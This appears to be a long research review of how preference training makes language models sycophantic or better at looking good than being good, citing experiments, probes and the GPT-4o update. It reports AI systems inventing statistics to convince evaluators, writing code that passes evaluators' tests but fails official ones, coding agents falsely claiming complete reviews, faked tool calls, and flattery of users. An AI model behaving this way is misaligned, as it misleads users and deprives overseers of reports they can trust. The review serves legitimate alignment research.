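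So sycophantic evidence doesn't move users' average belief toward or away from the truth, but each user becomes more certain. After many rounds, nearly everyone is sure one way or the other, and because the average can't change, about 30% are sure that the false claim is true.

Batista and Griffiths tested the idea on 557 people, who saw the numbers 2, 4, 6 and had to guess the rule behind them. The rule was that all three numbers were even. In each of three rounds, participants stated a guess and their confidence in it, and a chatbot based on GPT-5.1 gave them new examples.

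| How the chatbot chose examples | Found the rule | Change in confidence (points out of 100) |
|---|---|---|
| At random from sequences that fit the rule | 29.5% | −56.8 |
| To contradict the participant's guess | 14.1% | −20.6 |
| To fit the participant's guess | 8.4% | +9.5 |
| With no instructions on choosing them | 5.9% | +5.4 |

Without special instructions, the chatbot had much the same effect as one told to confirm people's guesses. Training on human feedback may not be the cause. Batista and Griffiths mention that the model may have taken a stated guess as a request to verify it. The task was also abstract, with nothing at stake, and people may defend a political or medical belief differently.

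In *Sycophantic Chatbots Cause Delusional Spiraling, Even in Ideal Bayesians*, Chandra, Kleiman-Weiner and colleagues (2026) model a chatbot that is sycophantic only some of the time. In each round, the user states an opinion on a yes-or-no question, and the chatbot privately looks at two pieces of evidence, each of which points to the truth 60% of the time. With probability s, it gives whatever reply most supports the user's stated opinion, even if that means inventing evidence. Otherwise, it truthfully reports one of the two pieces at random. The user starts out thinking both answers equally likely and trusts everything the chatbot reports.

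Each reply multiplies or divides the user's odds by 1.5, so reaching 99% confidence in the false answer takes 12 more replies in its favour than against it. Chandra and colleagues simulated 10,000 conversations of 100 rounds for each level of s. Users hardly ever reached that confidence with an impartial chatbot. They did so significantly more often even at s = 0.1, and in half of all conversations at s = 1, when the evidence has no connection to the truth and the user's first opinion decides the outcome.

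Preventing the chatbot from inventing evidence reduces the problem but doesn't remove it. A truthful sycophant can still choose which of the two pieces to report, and at least one of them supports the false answer 64% of the time. An impartial chatbot reports such evidence only 40% of the time. If a user is already almost sure of the false answer, his confidence therefore tends to keep growing when 0.4 + 0.24s is above 0.5, which means s is above about 0.42. If the chatbot can also invent evidence, the threshold falls to 0.17.

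Warning users also helps, but again not completely. Chandra and colleagues modelled a user who knows that the chatbot may be sycophantic and estimates from its replies how often it is. He reached false certainty much less often than an unwarned user, but still more often than with an impartial chatbot when s was between 0.1 and 0.5. At higher values of s, he noticed the pattern and stopped trusting the chatbot. A truthful sycophant misled him more than one that invented evidence, probably because selective truths are harder to detect.

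Models with a fixed evaluator count each endorsement of a false belief separately. Models whose evaluator can be influenced predict that the harm accumulates over a conversation, and that a chatbot can cause it without saying anything false. These models are simplified, since few people discuss one question for 100 rounds without hearing about it from anyone else.

### Do changed beliefs change the ratings?

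Neither model of rational users includes ratings or training, and the chatbot's behaviour never changes. But in the earlier calculation, the advantage of agreeing with a false claim depends on the evaluator's credence, c. For an evaluator who cares only about correctness, the advantage is 4c − 2. If sycophantic replies change c, they should also change the ratings that train the next model.

Suppose everyone starts with a credence of 0.3 in the false claim and rates the answers to their own messages. As in Batista and Griffiths' model, people state the claim in 30% of messages. Agreement has an advantage of −0.8 for the people who state it, so they choose agreement only 31% of the time. After many sycophantic conversations, the average credence is still 0.3 and 30% of messages still state the claim, but those messages now come from people who are almost certain of it. For them, agreement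 has an advantage of 2, so they choose it 88% of the time.

With a β of 1 and a base rate of 20%, training on the first set of ratings would lower agreement to 10%, and training on the second would raise it to 65%. Strangers drawn from the whole population would choose agreement about 35% of the time, only slightly more often than before. This is another reason to avoid author-coupled labelling.

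This loop works across rounds of training and doesn't require the system to plan. Training could also reward a system for changing a user's mind early in a conversation to get a better rating at the end, but only if earlier replies got credit for later ratings. Williams and colleagues tried training over conversations of up to ten steps. The training was unstable and didn't produce significantly more harmful behaviour than training over one or two steps. They expect better methods to make such manipulation more effective.

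Users' suspicion has the opposite effect, because someone who notices that a chatbot always agrees may discount what it says and rate it lower. However, Chandra and colleagues cite studies in which some people who noticed sycophancy became sceptical while others accepted or even welcomed it.

Besides the higher ratings, Rathje and colleagues found that brief conversations with sycophantic chatbots made people's attitudes more extreme and more certain, so both halves of the loop appear in their experiments. But this doesn't show that the change in attitudes caused the higher ratings, because people may have liked the replies for other reasons. To find out, researchers could randomly assign people to a sycophantic or a neutral chatbot, then ask both groups to rate the same new answers without saying which system wrote them. *Sycophantic AI makes human interaction feel more effortful and less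 satisfying* (2026) uses a neutral chatbot for comparison because a chatbot that challenges people may have effects of its own. If the sycophantic group became surer of a false claim and then preferred new answers that endorsed it, their changed beliefs would be affecting the ratings.

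## Do trained models look better than they are?

To test a language model for deceptive inflation, researchers need a measure of true quality that doesn't depend on the evaluators, such as an answer key. The evaluators must see or check only part of what makes an answer good, and researchers must measure both approval and true quality before and after training. Ideally, researchers would also train a second copy of the model on feedback from evaluators with fuller information. If only the first copy came to look better than it is, the evaluators' limited view would be the likely cause.

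### Wrong answers that convince people

*Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (Wen, Zhong and colleagues, 2024) used a design close to this one, and Lang and colleagues call it the work most closely related to their own. Llama-2-7B picked one of two answers to a question about a long passage and argued for its choice, while Deepseek-Coder-7B wrote Python programs. Three to five people, working without a time limit, had settled the right answer to each question, and each programming problem came with about 34 tests.

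The researchers trained one version of the question-answering model with a reward model fitted to people's judgements of similar answers and arguments, and another with a reward model fitted to votes on Chatbot Arena. For programming, they rewarded programs that passed the two easiest tests for the problem instead of using human judgements, because a trial had shown that evaluators usually check a program with two or three simple tests. These scores matched people's verdicts almost as well as the verdicts matched each other (correlations of 0.59 and 0.63).

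People then judged outputs from before and after training, on 250 questions per task. For the passages, 35 evaluators had three minutes per answer and could consult the text. For the programs, ten students had ten minutes per program and could run their own tests. Both groups earned more for correct verdicts, and neither knew which version of the model had produced an output.

To connect these results to the theory, let a correct output be worth 1 and a wrong one 0, and let the evaluator value an output at 1 if she approves it and 0 if she doesn't. The approval rate is then the apparent return, and the rate of correct outputs is the true return. The average overestimation error is the share of outputs that are wrong but approved, and the average underestimation error is the share that are correct but rejected. The evaluators' error rate is the sum of these two errors, and the approval rate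 minus the rate of correct outputs is the overestimation error minus the underestimation error, so we can solve for both.

| | Questions, task-specific reward | Questions, Chatbot Arena reward | Programming |
|---|---|---|---|
| Change in approval (points) | +6.0 | +9.4 | +14.3 |
| Evaluators' error rate | 42.9% → 58.5% | 40.8% → 48.2% | 31.3% → 45.7% |
| Share of wrong outputs approved | 41.0% → 65.1% | 46.7% → 70.2% | 29.6% → 47.9% |
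| Implied change in overestimation error (points) | +11 | +8 | +14 |
| Implied change in underestimation error (points) | +5 | −1 | 0 |

The last two rows assume that correctness didn't change. Wen and colleagues report that it barely rose, and each point of improvement would subtract half a point from the change in overestimation and add as much to the change in underestimation. All three models therefore show deceptive inflation relative to their untrained versions. Unlike in the theory, the people who judged the finished models did not provide the training reward, so the models had learned to convince people whose feedback they had never been trained on.

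The evaluators spent slightly longer on programs from the trained model (558 seconds against 540) and wrote slightly more tests, so they hadn't become careless. Their written explanations suggest what misled them. The question-answering model had learned to invent statistics, quote passages selectively and argue consistently for one answer, whereas the earlier version sometimes switched answers partway through its argument. The programming model wrote tangled code with fewer helper functions, so evaluators had to rely on their own tests, which its wrong programs often passed. One such program passed every test its evaluator wrote but only 27% of the official ones. The untrained model's program for the same problem passed 58% of the official tests but failed the evaluator's first test.

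Wen and colleagues also trained copies directly on the answer key and the full set of tests. These copies became more correct, but approval rose only slightly or fell, and false approvals rose much less than with the models trained on approval. On the passages, this training did not improve the copies' arguments, so evaluators often marked themselves unsure. The copies roughly represent the truly optimal policy in Lang and colleagues' theorem. Compared with them, the models trained on approval look better and mislead people more, as the theorem allows.

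### A reward model that never saw the story

Chandna, Fluri and Carroll tried to build on this work and found problems in its code, which they describe in *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?* The reward models for the question task never received the passage, so they could score an argument only on how plausible it sounded. The model being trained received only the opening of each passage. GPT-4o compared the full and shortened passages and classified about 86–88% of the shortened ones as lacking enough information to settle the answer.

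A model that could work out 13% of the answers and guessed the rest would be right about 57% of the time, so correctness could hardly rise. In a rerun of the original set-up, the trained model gave the same letter in about 98% of its answers.

Chandna and colleagues then repeated the Chatbot Arena version with the full passages, a newer model (Llama 3.1) and instructions to reason before answering. Accuracy rose from 49% to 72% as the reward increased. When they kept the newer model but brought back the problems with missing text, accuracy stayed near chance, although it no longer fell as the reward rose.

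Wen and colleagues replied to the critique in a version posted on the forum LessWrong, *Do language models really learn to mislead humans via RLHF*. They said they had deliberately withheld the passage from the reward model to imitate people who have no time to check a long text. They also said that smaller companies cut texts short in training.

A reward model without access to the passage is an extreme case of partial observability, and the theory predicts that it won't reward correct answers. The theory doesn't cover a policy without access to the passage, because Lang and colleagues assume that the system has full information about the state of the world. Such a policy lacks the information needed to identify correct answers, so training couldn't teach it to favor them.

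The repaired experiment had no human evaluators, so it didn't measure whether the remaining wrong answers became more convincing. Suppose people's approval of wrong answers had risen from 46.7% to 70.2%, as it did in the original study. Wrong answers fell from 51% of the total before training to 28% after, so the share of all answers that were both wrong and approved would have fallen from 24% to 20%. Each mistake would be harder to catch, but there would be no deceptive inflation relative to the starting model. Whether training inflates a model's apparent quality therefore depends partly on how much room there is to improve its real quality.

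The programming result seems more reliable. About 30% of the problem descriptions were also cut short, and a limit on program length may have encouraged dense code, but Chandna and colleagues say they would be somewhat surprised if these flaws explained most of the effect. However, the reward in this experiment came from a program. The result therefore shows that optimising for the checks people usually make can mislead people, but it doesn't show that people's own ratings had this effect.

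### What a chatbot claims when it doesn't know

The shopping scenarios in Liang and colleagues' hindsight study avoid the problem of missing text because the researchers control what the chatbot knows about the products and show the customer only the prices. In *Machine Bullshit*, Liang, Hu and colleagues (2025) compared Llama-3-8B before and after training on immediate ratings. They told the model that the cheapest product had the feature the customer wanted, told it that the product lacked the feature, or told it nothing about the feature. The table shows how often the model made each claim.

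| What the chatbot knew | Claimed the product had the feature | Said it was uncertain | Said the product lacked it |
|---|---|---|---|
| The product has it | 87.5% → 97.8% | 8.8% → 1.0% | 3.7% → 1.2% |
| Nothing | 20.9% → 84.5% | 62.3% → 9.7% | 16.8% → 5.8% |
| The product lacks it | 11.8% → 67.9% | 26.3% → 6.3% | 61.9% → 25.8% |

These numbers allow a rough check of the reweighting formula. A customer who can't see the feature can't reward a claim more for being true. If the reward depends only on which claim the chatbot makes, training should multiply the odds of one claim against another by the same factor, whatever the chatbot knows. For a positive claim against an admission of uncertainty, the factor is 26 when the chatbot knew nothing and 24 when it knew that the feature was missing. For a positive claim against a negative one, the factors are 12 and 14. These pairs match closely, but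 when the product had the feature, the factors are only about 10 and 3.

The paper concludes that training increased false claims more when the truth was unknown. The factors suggest this happened because training discouraged admitting uncertainty more strongly than saying the feature was missing. Before training, a chatbot that didn't know the truth mostly admitted uncertainty, so more of its answers were the kind that training strongly discouraged.

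The model still seemed to have the correct information. The researchers estimated its beliefs from the probabilities it gave to multiple-choice answers, and found that its claims had become much less closely related to those beliefs. They describe it as uncommitted to reporting the truth rather than confused about it. This fits Lang and colleagues' description of a system that has the relevant information and learns not to pass it on.

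Another language model judged how often the chatbot made claims without evidence. Such claims rose by 55.6% in the shopping scenarios. The increase was much smaller in new settings, at 9.4% across 2,400 scenarios with other kinds of assistant and 4.2% on political questions. Misleading statements that were literally true also became more common and more damaging. Other things being equal, an answer containing one lowered the customer's real result by an average of 0.49 before training and 0.89 after.

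The training ratings came from a simulated customer, so the study tests what happens when a model is optimised for ratings from someone with a limited view, not what people reward. The hindsight results from Liang and colleagues still suggest that the limited view caused much of the harm, since the same simulated customer's ratings led to better advice once the customer saw the outcomes.

Preference training doesn't increase every kind of dishonesty. *Strategic Dishonesty Can Undermine AI Safety Evaluations of Frontier LLMs* (2025) compared publicly available models after instruction tuning and after DPO. The instruction-tuned models faked compliance slightly more often, but the difference was not statistically significant (p = 0.44). The comparison used six checkpoints, enough to detect only a large effect, and faking compliance with a request is a different behaviour from overstating the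 quality of one's own work.

### Reports of work that never happened

In Lang and colleagues' installation examples, agents hide what they did. The closest real cases are coding agents that tell users they have completed work or run checks when their own records show otherwise.

*Quantifying Overclaiming Propensity in Frontier LLM Agents* (Smyth, Mantilla-Ramos et al., 2026) tested twelve models on five review tasks, such as a security audit, that required them to look at every file. A file counted as covered if the agent had seen a single line unique to it. Even by this lenient standard, 67.9% of the 1,140 runs missed at least one file. In 52.8% of the incomplete runs, the agent claimed to have reviewed everything, and in another 27.5% it didn't mention the missed files.

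A user who reads only the final report has the same problem as the evaluator with a silent log. Assuming no complete review came with a disclaimer, 988 reports gave no sign of a gap, and only 366 of them (37%) came from runs that had covered every file. An accurate evaluator would therefore assign a 63% probability to a hidden gap in such a report. Agents that falsely claimed a complete review missed 58.2% of the defects that the researchers had planted, compared with 32.4% for agents that had covered every file. The researchers chose large, scattered collections of files because simpler ones didn't reliably produce this behaviour, so the rates don't apply to coding work in general.

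Other studies suggest that when agents misreport their own work, they mostly overstate their success. In *Characterizing and Detecting Unfaithful Work Reports by Coding Agents* (2026), 69.3% of the unfaithful claims overstated the agent's success. One agent passed 225 tests and reported that it was done, but it had pushed its work to a branch that the requested change didn't use. *AgentSWE* (2026) studied agents that build or improve other agents. The records contradicted nine of the final reports, all of which claimed completion. They contradicted none of the 21 reports that admitted partial completion or failure.

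Some agents overclaim without hiding the evidence. *Markdown Is Not a Firewall* (2026) reports 13 exaggerated claims, each confirmed by hand. In one message, the agent first said that both functions were implemented and then mentioned that its own tests failed. An evaluator who read the whole message wouldn't be fooled. The study also screened 504 steps for test tampering and found no case where an agent had told the software to skip a test.

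Developers now look for this behaviour too. Smyth and colleagues report that Anthropic's system cards, the documents it publishes about new models, include scores for false claims of completion, and that OpenAI's card for GPT-5.6 lists overclaiming success as a misaligned behaviour in coding. OpenAI's *GPT-5.4 Thinking* system card includes a test of whether the model uses a calculator tool to avoid giving citations. OpenAI had found this behaviour in GPT-5.1 Thinking and classed it as deceptive.

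Measured dishonesty varies greatly with the test. Digital Applied (2026), a company that reviewed Anthropic's card for Claude Fable 5, reports a 4.6% rate of dishonest code summaries for the model, down from 65.2% for Claude Sonnet 4.6. But in Smyth and colleagues' tasks, Fable 5 gave misleading reports in 40 of its 53 incomplete runs.

### Human raters or automated graders?

These measurements cover only finished agents, so they don't show which part of training, if any, taught the agents to overclaim. Modern coding agents learn partly from automated graders, which are programs or models that score their attempts. According to Smyth and colleagues, OpenAI says its model o3 made false claims about its own actions because graders rewarded attempts that looked successful.

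A grader that reads only a final report also has a partial view, so the identity behind Lang and colleagues' theorem applies to its scores too. But we can't use such cases to test their model of how people's beliefs shape the reward.

Smyth and colleagues also offer an explanation in which nobody was fooled. The training tasks may have been so easy that agents always did the work they reported. Training would then have rewarded doing the work and reporting it equally, and the difference between the two would appear only when a later task made the work tedious. Under this explanation, harder training tasks might have helped, but better-informed evaluators wouldn't have, because the reports were true.

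OpenAI's remedy for o3 was to include impossible tasks in training and reward the model for admitting failure. In the CUDA example, this would mean raising the value of a visible error. The later GPT-5.6 models still gave misleading reports in 93.6% of their incomplete reviews. They could have completed those reviews, so what models learned from impossible tasks may not have carried over to work that an agent could do but didn't.

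Showing graders more of the record may also fail if the agent can alter the record. METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems, examined an incident in which OpenAI's agents hacked the company Hugging Face while trying to game a test. Smyth and colleagues cite METR's findings that agents that expected the scorer to inspect their actions experimented with tampering, and that at least 96 of roughly 1,300 transcripts contained clearly faked tool calls. Lang and colleagues' model does not include this kind of tampering, because the function that turns events into observations is fixed.

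### Long answers and displays of effort

Overjustification is harder to find. Long answers are an obvious candidate, and Wen and colleagues cite a 2023 study by Singhal and others in which training on votes from the website Stack Exchange led a model to write longer but worse answers. But evaluators may prefer long answers because a full explanation lets them confirm that an answer is right, or simply because they like length.

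Suppose a correct answer is worth 10, a wrong one 0, and reading a long explanation subtracts 1. An evaluator who thinks a short answer is 70% likely to be right values it at 7. If a long version proves the answer is right, she values that version at 9 and prefers it by 2. A second evaluator already knows both versions are right but enjoys long answers enough to add 3 to their value. She values the short one at 10 and the long one at 12, so she also prefers the long one by 2. If α is 1, both evaluators choose the long answer 88% of the time.

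If both evaluators learn from a reliable source that both answers are correct, the first now prefers the short answer by 1 and chooses the long one only 27% of the time. The second still chooses the long one 88% of the time. So a preference for length suggests overjustification if it disappears when evaluators can verify the answers, and a taste for length if it persists. Researchers would also need to include long answers that are wrong. If evaluators take length as a sign of quality, they will overrate these answers, and training on their choices would produce inflation instead. For a full test, researchers would then train one model on each set of choices and check whether the better-informed choices led to shorter answers and better results.

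None of the experiments described here made this comparison, but Wen and colleagues' results provide some relevant evidence. The copy trained on the answer key gave correct answers with unconvincing arguments, and evaluators often did not approve them. Overjustification could help in such cases, because a better explanation would win approval that the answer already deserved. Yet in the models trained on approval, the implied underestimation error hardly fell in any of the three experiments, and in one it rose by about 5 points. The programming model learned to write code that was harder to inspect, rather than to display its work.

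*Machine Bullshit* reports another possible case of overjustification, though a simpler explanation seems to be that raters like the style. After training, flowery language without substance became 39.8% more common in the shopping scenarios, with no significant effect on the customer's real result. For this to be overjustification, the language would have to correct an undervaluation by the rater and make the real result worse, and there is no sign of either.

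The evidence that training makes people approve more wrong answers therefore comes mainly from Wen and colleagues, while overjustification is still a prediction, with no clear example in a language model. None of these experiments varied the evaluators' trust, so they also don't show whether trusting evaluators lead to concealment and suspicious ones to displays of work. Wen and colleagues may even have narrowed the range of trust, because they selected people to judge the passages by excluding those who made too many mistakes, particularly anyone who blindly agreed with the model's arguments.

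## Sycophancy predicted and measured: direction, size and form

Researchers can test the theory of sycophancy without knowing what any evaluator believes. They can use an existing reward model to score answers that agree with a user and answers that correct one, then check whether optimising against that reward model changes a language model's rate of agreement in the direction the scores predict. The amount and form of sycophancy that training will produce are harder to predict.

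### Prompts sorted by their tilt

Shapira and colleagues ran this test on factual questions, such as whether muscle can turn into fat. In some prompts, the user suggests an answer but admits to being unsure. In others, the model has already answered and the user replies, "I don't think that's right. Are you sure?" For each prompt, the researchers generated 64 answers with an instruction to support the user's view and 64 with an instruction to put factual accuracy first. They scored the answers with three open reward models, all fitted to human comparisons, and used the scores to calculate the tilt on each prompt.

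The tilt was positive on roughly 30–40% of prompts, and slightly more often when the user challenged an earlier answer than when the user suggested one. The share was similar for all three reward models, even though they range from 0.4 billion to 7 billion parameters. The paper calls this share a "sycophancy rate", but it measures how often the reward favours agreement, not how often any assistant agrees with users.

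The researchers then sorted the prompts by the sign of their tilt. For each prompt, they drew N answers from a different language model and used the same reward model to select the best one. As N grew, the selected answers agreed with the user more often on prompts with a positive tilt and less often on prompts with a negative one, as the theory predicts.

This result makes sampling error alone an unlikely explanation for the positive tilts. Suppose rewards within each group have a standard deviation of 1 and the true tilt is −0.1 on every prompt. With 64 answers per group, the measured tilt has a standard error of 0.18, so 29% of prompts would by chance appear to favour agreement. But in that case, selection would have lowered agreement in both groups.

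In other respects the test is fairly easy to pass. Best-of-N keeps the highest-scoring answers, so if agreeing answers score higher, it will usually keep more of them. The prediction could still have failed if the tilt had not carried over from instructed answers to ordinary ones, or if a few exceptional answers had reversed the effect at high N. The experiment had no human evaluators and measured only the tilt of the rewards, not the bias in the choices behind them, so it doesn't test the theorems that trace the tilt to people's preferences.

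### What else the tilt could reflect

The two instructions changed more than whether an answer agreed with the user. The instruction to agree also barred the model from acknowledging that the user could be wrong. In the paper's example, the agreeing answer includes "you're basically right", while the correcting answer opens with "Actually". Shapira and colleagues acknowledge that reward models may give higher scores to an assertive or encouraging style, and that they did not control for length or sentiment intensity.

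Suppose a reward model adds 0.5 for a warm tone and 0.3 for a true answer. A warm agreement with a false claim then scores 0.2 higher than a blunt correction, although the correction would score 0.3 higher if both were warm. Researchers could separate the effects of tone and truth by also scoring warm corrections and blunt agreements. This is less of a problem for the best-of-N test because it used ordinary answers, but ordinary agreements may also be warmer than ordinary corrections.

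Some of the prompts also fit the definition of sycophancy poorly. In 1,817 of the prompts on the paper's list, about a fifth of the total, the user suggests the correct answer. Both instructions then call for a true answer, so any tilt would have to come from style or chance. Elsewhere the paper describes the user's suggestion as always favouring an incorrect option, so the researchers may have left these 1,817 prompts out. In another prompt, the user asks the model for its favourite colour and suggests blue, which is not a false belief.

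The researchers chose small reward models because they had to score many answers with little compute, and they note that deployed systems often use much larger, proprietary ones. The similar results from 0.4 to 7 billion parameters suggest that a moderate increase in size doesn't remove the tilt, but they don't show what happens beyond that range.

### Why agreement can rise overall

Shapira and colleagues also examined a model trained with proximal policy optimisation (PPO), a common reinforcement learning algorithm. Across the full set of prompts, it was more sycophantic than its starting model, even though the three reward models favoured correction on most prompts.

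The PPO model probably learned from a reward model other than the three that the researchers measured. Hugging Face's *rlhflow-llama-3-sft-segment Model Card* documents another reward model, with 7.5 billion parameters, whose name matches the PPO model's. Hugging Face's *phi-instruct-segment-ppo Model Card*, for a related model from the same developers, lists a collection of public comparisons that includes HH-RLHF. It also describes rewards for segments of an answer, whereas the theory assumes one reward for the whole answer.

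So the comparison is evidence that training on one reward fitted to public preference data raised agreement, but it doesn't show that the measured tilts predict the effect of reinforcement learning. A better test would measure that reward's tilt on the same prompts, then check whether PPO raised agreement where the tilt was positive and lowered it elsewhere.

Even with the same reward, however, agreement could rise overall while the reward favoured correction on most prompts. As the earlier chapter on optimisation showed, this can happen when the base policy agrees more often on the prompts where the reward favours agreement. Strong optimisation can have the same effect even if the base rate is the same on every prompt. The table shows the overall rate of agreement after training when the tilt is +0.8 on 35% of prompts and −0.8 on the rest, with constant rewards within each group.

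| Rate before training | β = 1 | β = 3 | β = 5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 5% | 13% | 26% |
| 20% | 19% | 27% | 33% |
| 50% | 44% | 37% | 36% |

As β grows, agreement approaches 100% on the prompts with a positive tilt and 0% on the others. The overall rate therefore approaches 35%, whatever the starting rate. A model that starts well below this level ends up more sycophantic, and one that starts above it ends up less so. With a base rate of 20%, the direction of the effect changes as optimisation becomes stronger.

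### What a numerical forecast needs

The range in that table shows how little the share of positive tilts reveals about size. To forecast how often a trained assistant will endorse false beliefs, someone would need to know:

- how often the base policy agrees on each kind of prompt, once the user has stated the false belief;
- the rewards of agreeing and correcting answers, including the rare high ones;
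- how strongly training optimised against those rewards;
- how often real users state false beliefs, and which ones.

A forecast for a fixed set of test questions needs only the first three, but the last determines how many people are affected. If 2% of conversations contain a false belief and the assistant endorses it in 30% of those, it misleads users in 6 out of every 1,000 conversations.

Optimisation strength is hard to determine from the training settings alone. Some open-source training software sets the penalty's coefficient to 0.01 by default, which corresponds to a β of 100. At the exact optimum, even a tilt of 0.05 would then multiply the odds of agreement by 148. Training usually stops well before the model reaches that optimum, so a forecaster would also have to measure how far the model has moved.

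Researchers can measure the base rate for any open model, and the rewards too if the developer has released the reward model. OpenAI's accounts of the GPT-4o update, discussed below, give none of the four inputs for its assistant. Shapira and colleagues predicted a direction but not a rate. Because the formula for best-of-N is exact, they could also have used the base rate and the scores of the instructed answers to predict a rate for each N, then compared it with the rate they observed.

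Solving the formula for βΔ gives a rough estimate of the effect in open models. Yang and colleagues measured how preference training changed three models' results on the test where the user objects to a correct answer. If each model responded in the same way to every question, those changes correspond to βΔ values of +0.14, −0.22 and −0.23. These are much smaller in magnitude than the 0.8 used in the examples here, although the effects on individual questions may be larger and partly cancel out.

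### Agreement learned before preference training

Perez and colleagues brought sycophancy to wide attention in 2022, using tests that language models helped to write. Later papers cite their work as evidence that sycophancy increases with a model's size and that RLHF can amplify it. Yang and colleagues took their three tests from that work and found that most of the sycophancy was already present before preference training.

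Yang and colleagues also looked for the source of sycophancy in the training data. They found a direction in each model's internal activity that controlled sycophancy, then measured how strongly each data set activated it. For all three models, the four data sets that activated it most strongly came from instruction tuning, which also used much more data than preference training. They conclude that sycophancy may be due more to developers' choice of training data than to human preferences.

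That conclusion doesn't fully rule out human preferences as a cause. In *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy*, OpenAI explains that its sample answers for instruction tuning come from people or from existing models. If the existing models had learned from human feedback to agree with users, instruction tuning would pass that tendency on to the new model.

Tests of untuned models, which have had only pretraining, suggest that two kinds of agreement have different origins. *Locating Sycophancy Across Training Stages in Open Language Models* tested 13 model versions from five families. Every untuned model already deferred to claims in the prompt. It also deferred to some sources more than others, in the same order as its later versions did, so post-training hadn't created this difference between sources. However, untuned models seldom gave up an answer they had already stated when the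 user objected, while every post-trained version did give up answers this way.

Models seem to start deferring to claims very early in training. *The Development of Sycophancy in Language Models* (2026) describes a study in which OLMo-2, an openly documented model, became sensitive to a suggested answer within the first few billion tokens of pretraining (a token is a word or part of one). Another study it describes found directions for sycophancy and other traits early in the pretraining of two models that could still be used to steer them after post-training.

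One plausible reason is that text often repeats or builds on its earlier claims, so a model trained to predict text learns to do the same. Shapira and colleagues' theory takes the base policy as given, so it neither supports nor contradicts this explanation.

The theory is more informative about yielding to objections, because that behaviour appears during post-training. But preference training has little effect on behaviour that is rare in the base policy, so an earlier stage, such as instruction tuning, probably has to make yielding reasonably common.

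### The GPT-4o update

OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) describes an update to GPT-4o that changed the rewards used in training and finished rolling out on 25 April 2025. The updated model flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled anger and encouraged impulsive actions. By 27 April, OpenAI had seen enough to change the model's standing instructions, and on 28 April it began restoring the previous version.

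An earlier post, OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, attributed the problem to too much focus on short-term feedback. According to the longer account, the update added a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, alongside changes to how the model used memory and newer data. OpenAI believes these changes together weakened its main reward signal, "which had been holding sycophancy in check".

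This explanation fits the theory well. If the total reward is a weighted sum of several signals, its tilt is the same weighted sum of their tilts, so changing only the weights can switch training from lowering agreement to raising it. Suppose the main signal has a tilt of −0.5, users' ratings have a tilt of +0.8, β is 3, and the base policy agrees 20% of the time. With 20% of the weight on users' ratings, the total tilt is −0.24 and agreement falls to 11%. With 50%, the total tilt is +0.15 and agreement rises to 28%.

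The same arithmetic could explain why testing the changes separately didn't reveal the problem. According to OpenAI, each change had looked beneficial individually, but together they may have tipped the balance. If the original tilt is −0.24 and three changes each add 0.1, the tilt stays negative with any one or two of them and becomes positive with all three.

The new signal also came from the people who wrote the prompts. Shapira and colleagues expect such author-coupled labelling to increase sycophancy. OpenAI acknowledges that user feedback can sometimes favour more agreeable answers.

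However, the episode has serious gaps as a natural experiment. There is good evidence that the update caused the change, because the behaviour appeared with the update and OpenAI describes the restored version as more balanced. But several parts of training changed at once, so the episode doesn't show how much the ratings contributed. In the longer account, OpenAI reported that memory sometimes made sycophancy worse, but it had no evidence of a general effect. Neither account gives the weights of the reward signals, their tilts or the rate of sycophancy before and after the update. OpenAI's launch process had no evaluation for sycophancy, so it may not have had a comparable measurement from before the update. Most of the behaviours OpenAI describes involve emotional validation and flattery, which the narrow definition of sycophancy excludes.

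Before releasing the update, OpenAI gave the new model to a small number of users and compared their ratings, preferences and usage with those of other users. The results were positive, but some expert testers felt that the model's behaviour was slightly off. OpenAI trusted the users' response and released the update. In Lang and colleagues' terms, it used apparent return to check a model that it had partly trained on apparent return, so the check could not be expected to reveal a fault that users liked. OpenAI has since added sycophancy evaluations to its launch process and said it would block a launch over behavioural problems even if user tests looked good.

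### One behaviour or several?

The covariance theorem applies to any measurable property of an answer, so the theory can describe praise, emotional validation or yielding to objections as easily as agreement with a false belief. Each property has its own tilt. Suppose praise adds 0.8 to the reward, false agreement subtracts 0.8, and each occurs independently in 20% of answers before training. Training with β = 1 then raises praise to 36% and lowers false agreement to 10%. A single score for "sycophancy" could miss both changes.

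Work on models' internal activity supports treating some of these behaviours separately. Vennemeyer and colleagues compared the directions for sycophantic and genuine agreement in Qwen3-30B, using a similarity measure that is 1 for identical directions and 0 for unrelated ones. It was about 0.99 in the early layers and about 0.07 by layer 25, so the model first represented agreement in general and only later whether the user was right. Praise had a separate direction throughout. Averaged over layers, steering the model towards sycophantic agreement changed that behaviour by 16.6 percentage points and no other behaviour by more than 1.0. The separation was less clean in an 8-billion-parameter Llama model, where steering praise changed praise by 38.8 points and another behaviour by 7.9.

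Whether agreement about facts is separate from agreement about opinions depends on the model. In *Dissociating the Internal Representations of Sycophancy in LLMs*, Baez, Karny and Pataranutaporn (2026) gave models conversations in which the assistant had corrected a false claim or taken a neutral position on an opinion, and the user then pushed back. They trained a linear probe to recognise yielding in one kind of conversation and tested it on the other. A score of 1 means the probe always ranks a sycophantic answer above a non-sycophantic one, and 0.5 is chance.

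| Probe | Gemma-3-12B | Llama-3.1-8B |
|---|---|---|
| Trained and tested on facts | 0.98 | 0.91 |
| Trained on facts, tested on opinions | 0.91 | 0.61 |
| Trained and tested on opinions | 0.93 | 0.92 |
| Trained on opinions, tested on facts | 0.87 | 0.70 |

Gemma appears to use much the same representation for sycophancy about facts and about opinions, while Llama's representations are more distinct. Steering gave a similar result. In Llama, a separate direction for each kind of sycophancy also reduced yielding further than a combined one, with a lowest acceptable rate of 9% instead of 11% for facts and 7% instead of 14% for opinions. Baez and colleagues caution that their conversations about facts and opinions may differ in other ways that a probe could detect.

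Training can change both behaviours together even if the model represents them separately, because they may occur together in its answers. Suppose half of the base policy's answers contain praise, and it agrees with a false belief in 40% of those answers and 10% of the others, an overall rate of 25%. If evaluators give a reward of 1 for praise and nothing else, training with β = 1 raises the share of answers with praise from 50% to 73%. Agreement with the false belief also rises, to 32%, because it is more common in answers that contain praise.

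Social sycophancy is a wider group of behaviours. The ELEPHANT benchmark defines it as excessive protection of a user's self-image, either by affirming the user or by avoiding challenging them. This covers much of what went wrong with GPT-4o. If someone asks whether they were right to shout at a friend, a model may comfort them without saying anything false, so a measure that counts only endorsements of false beliefs would miss it.

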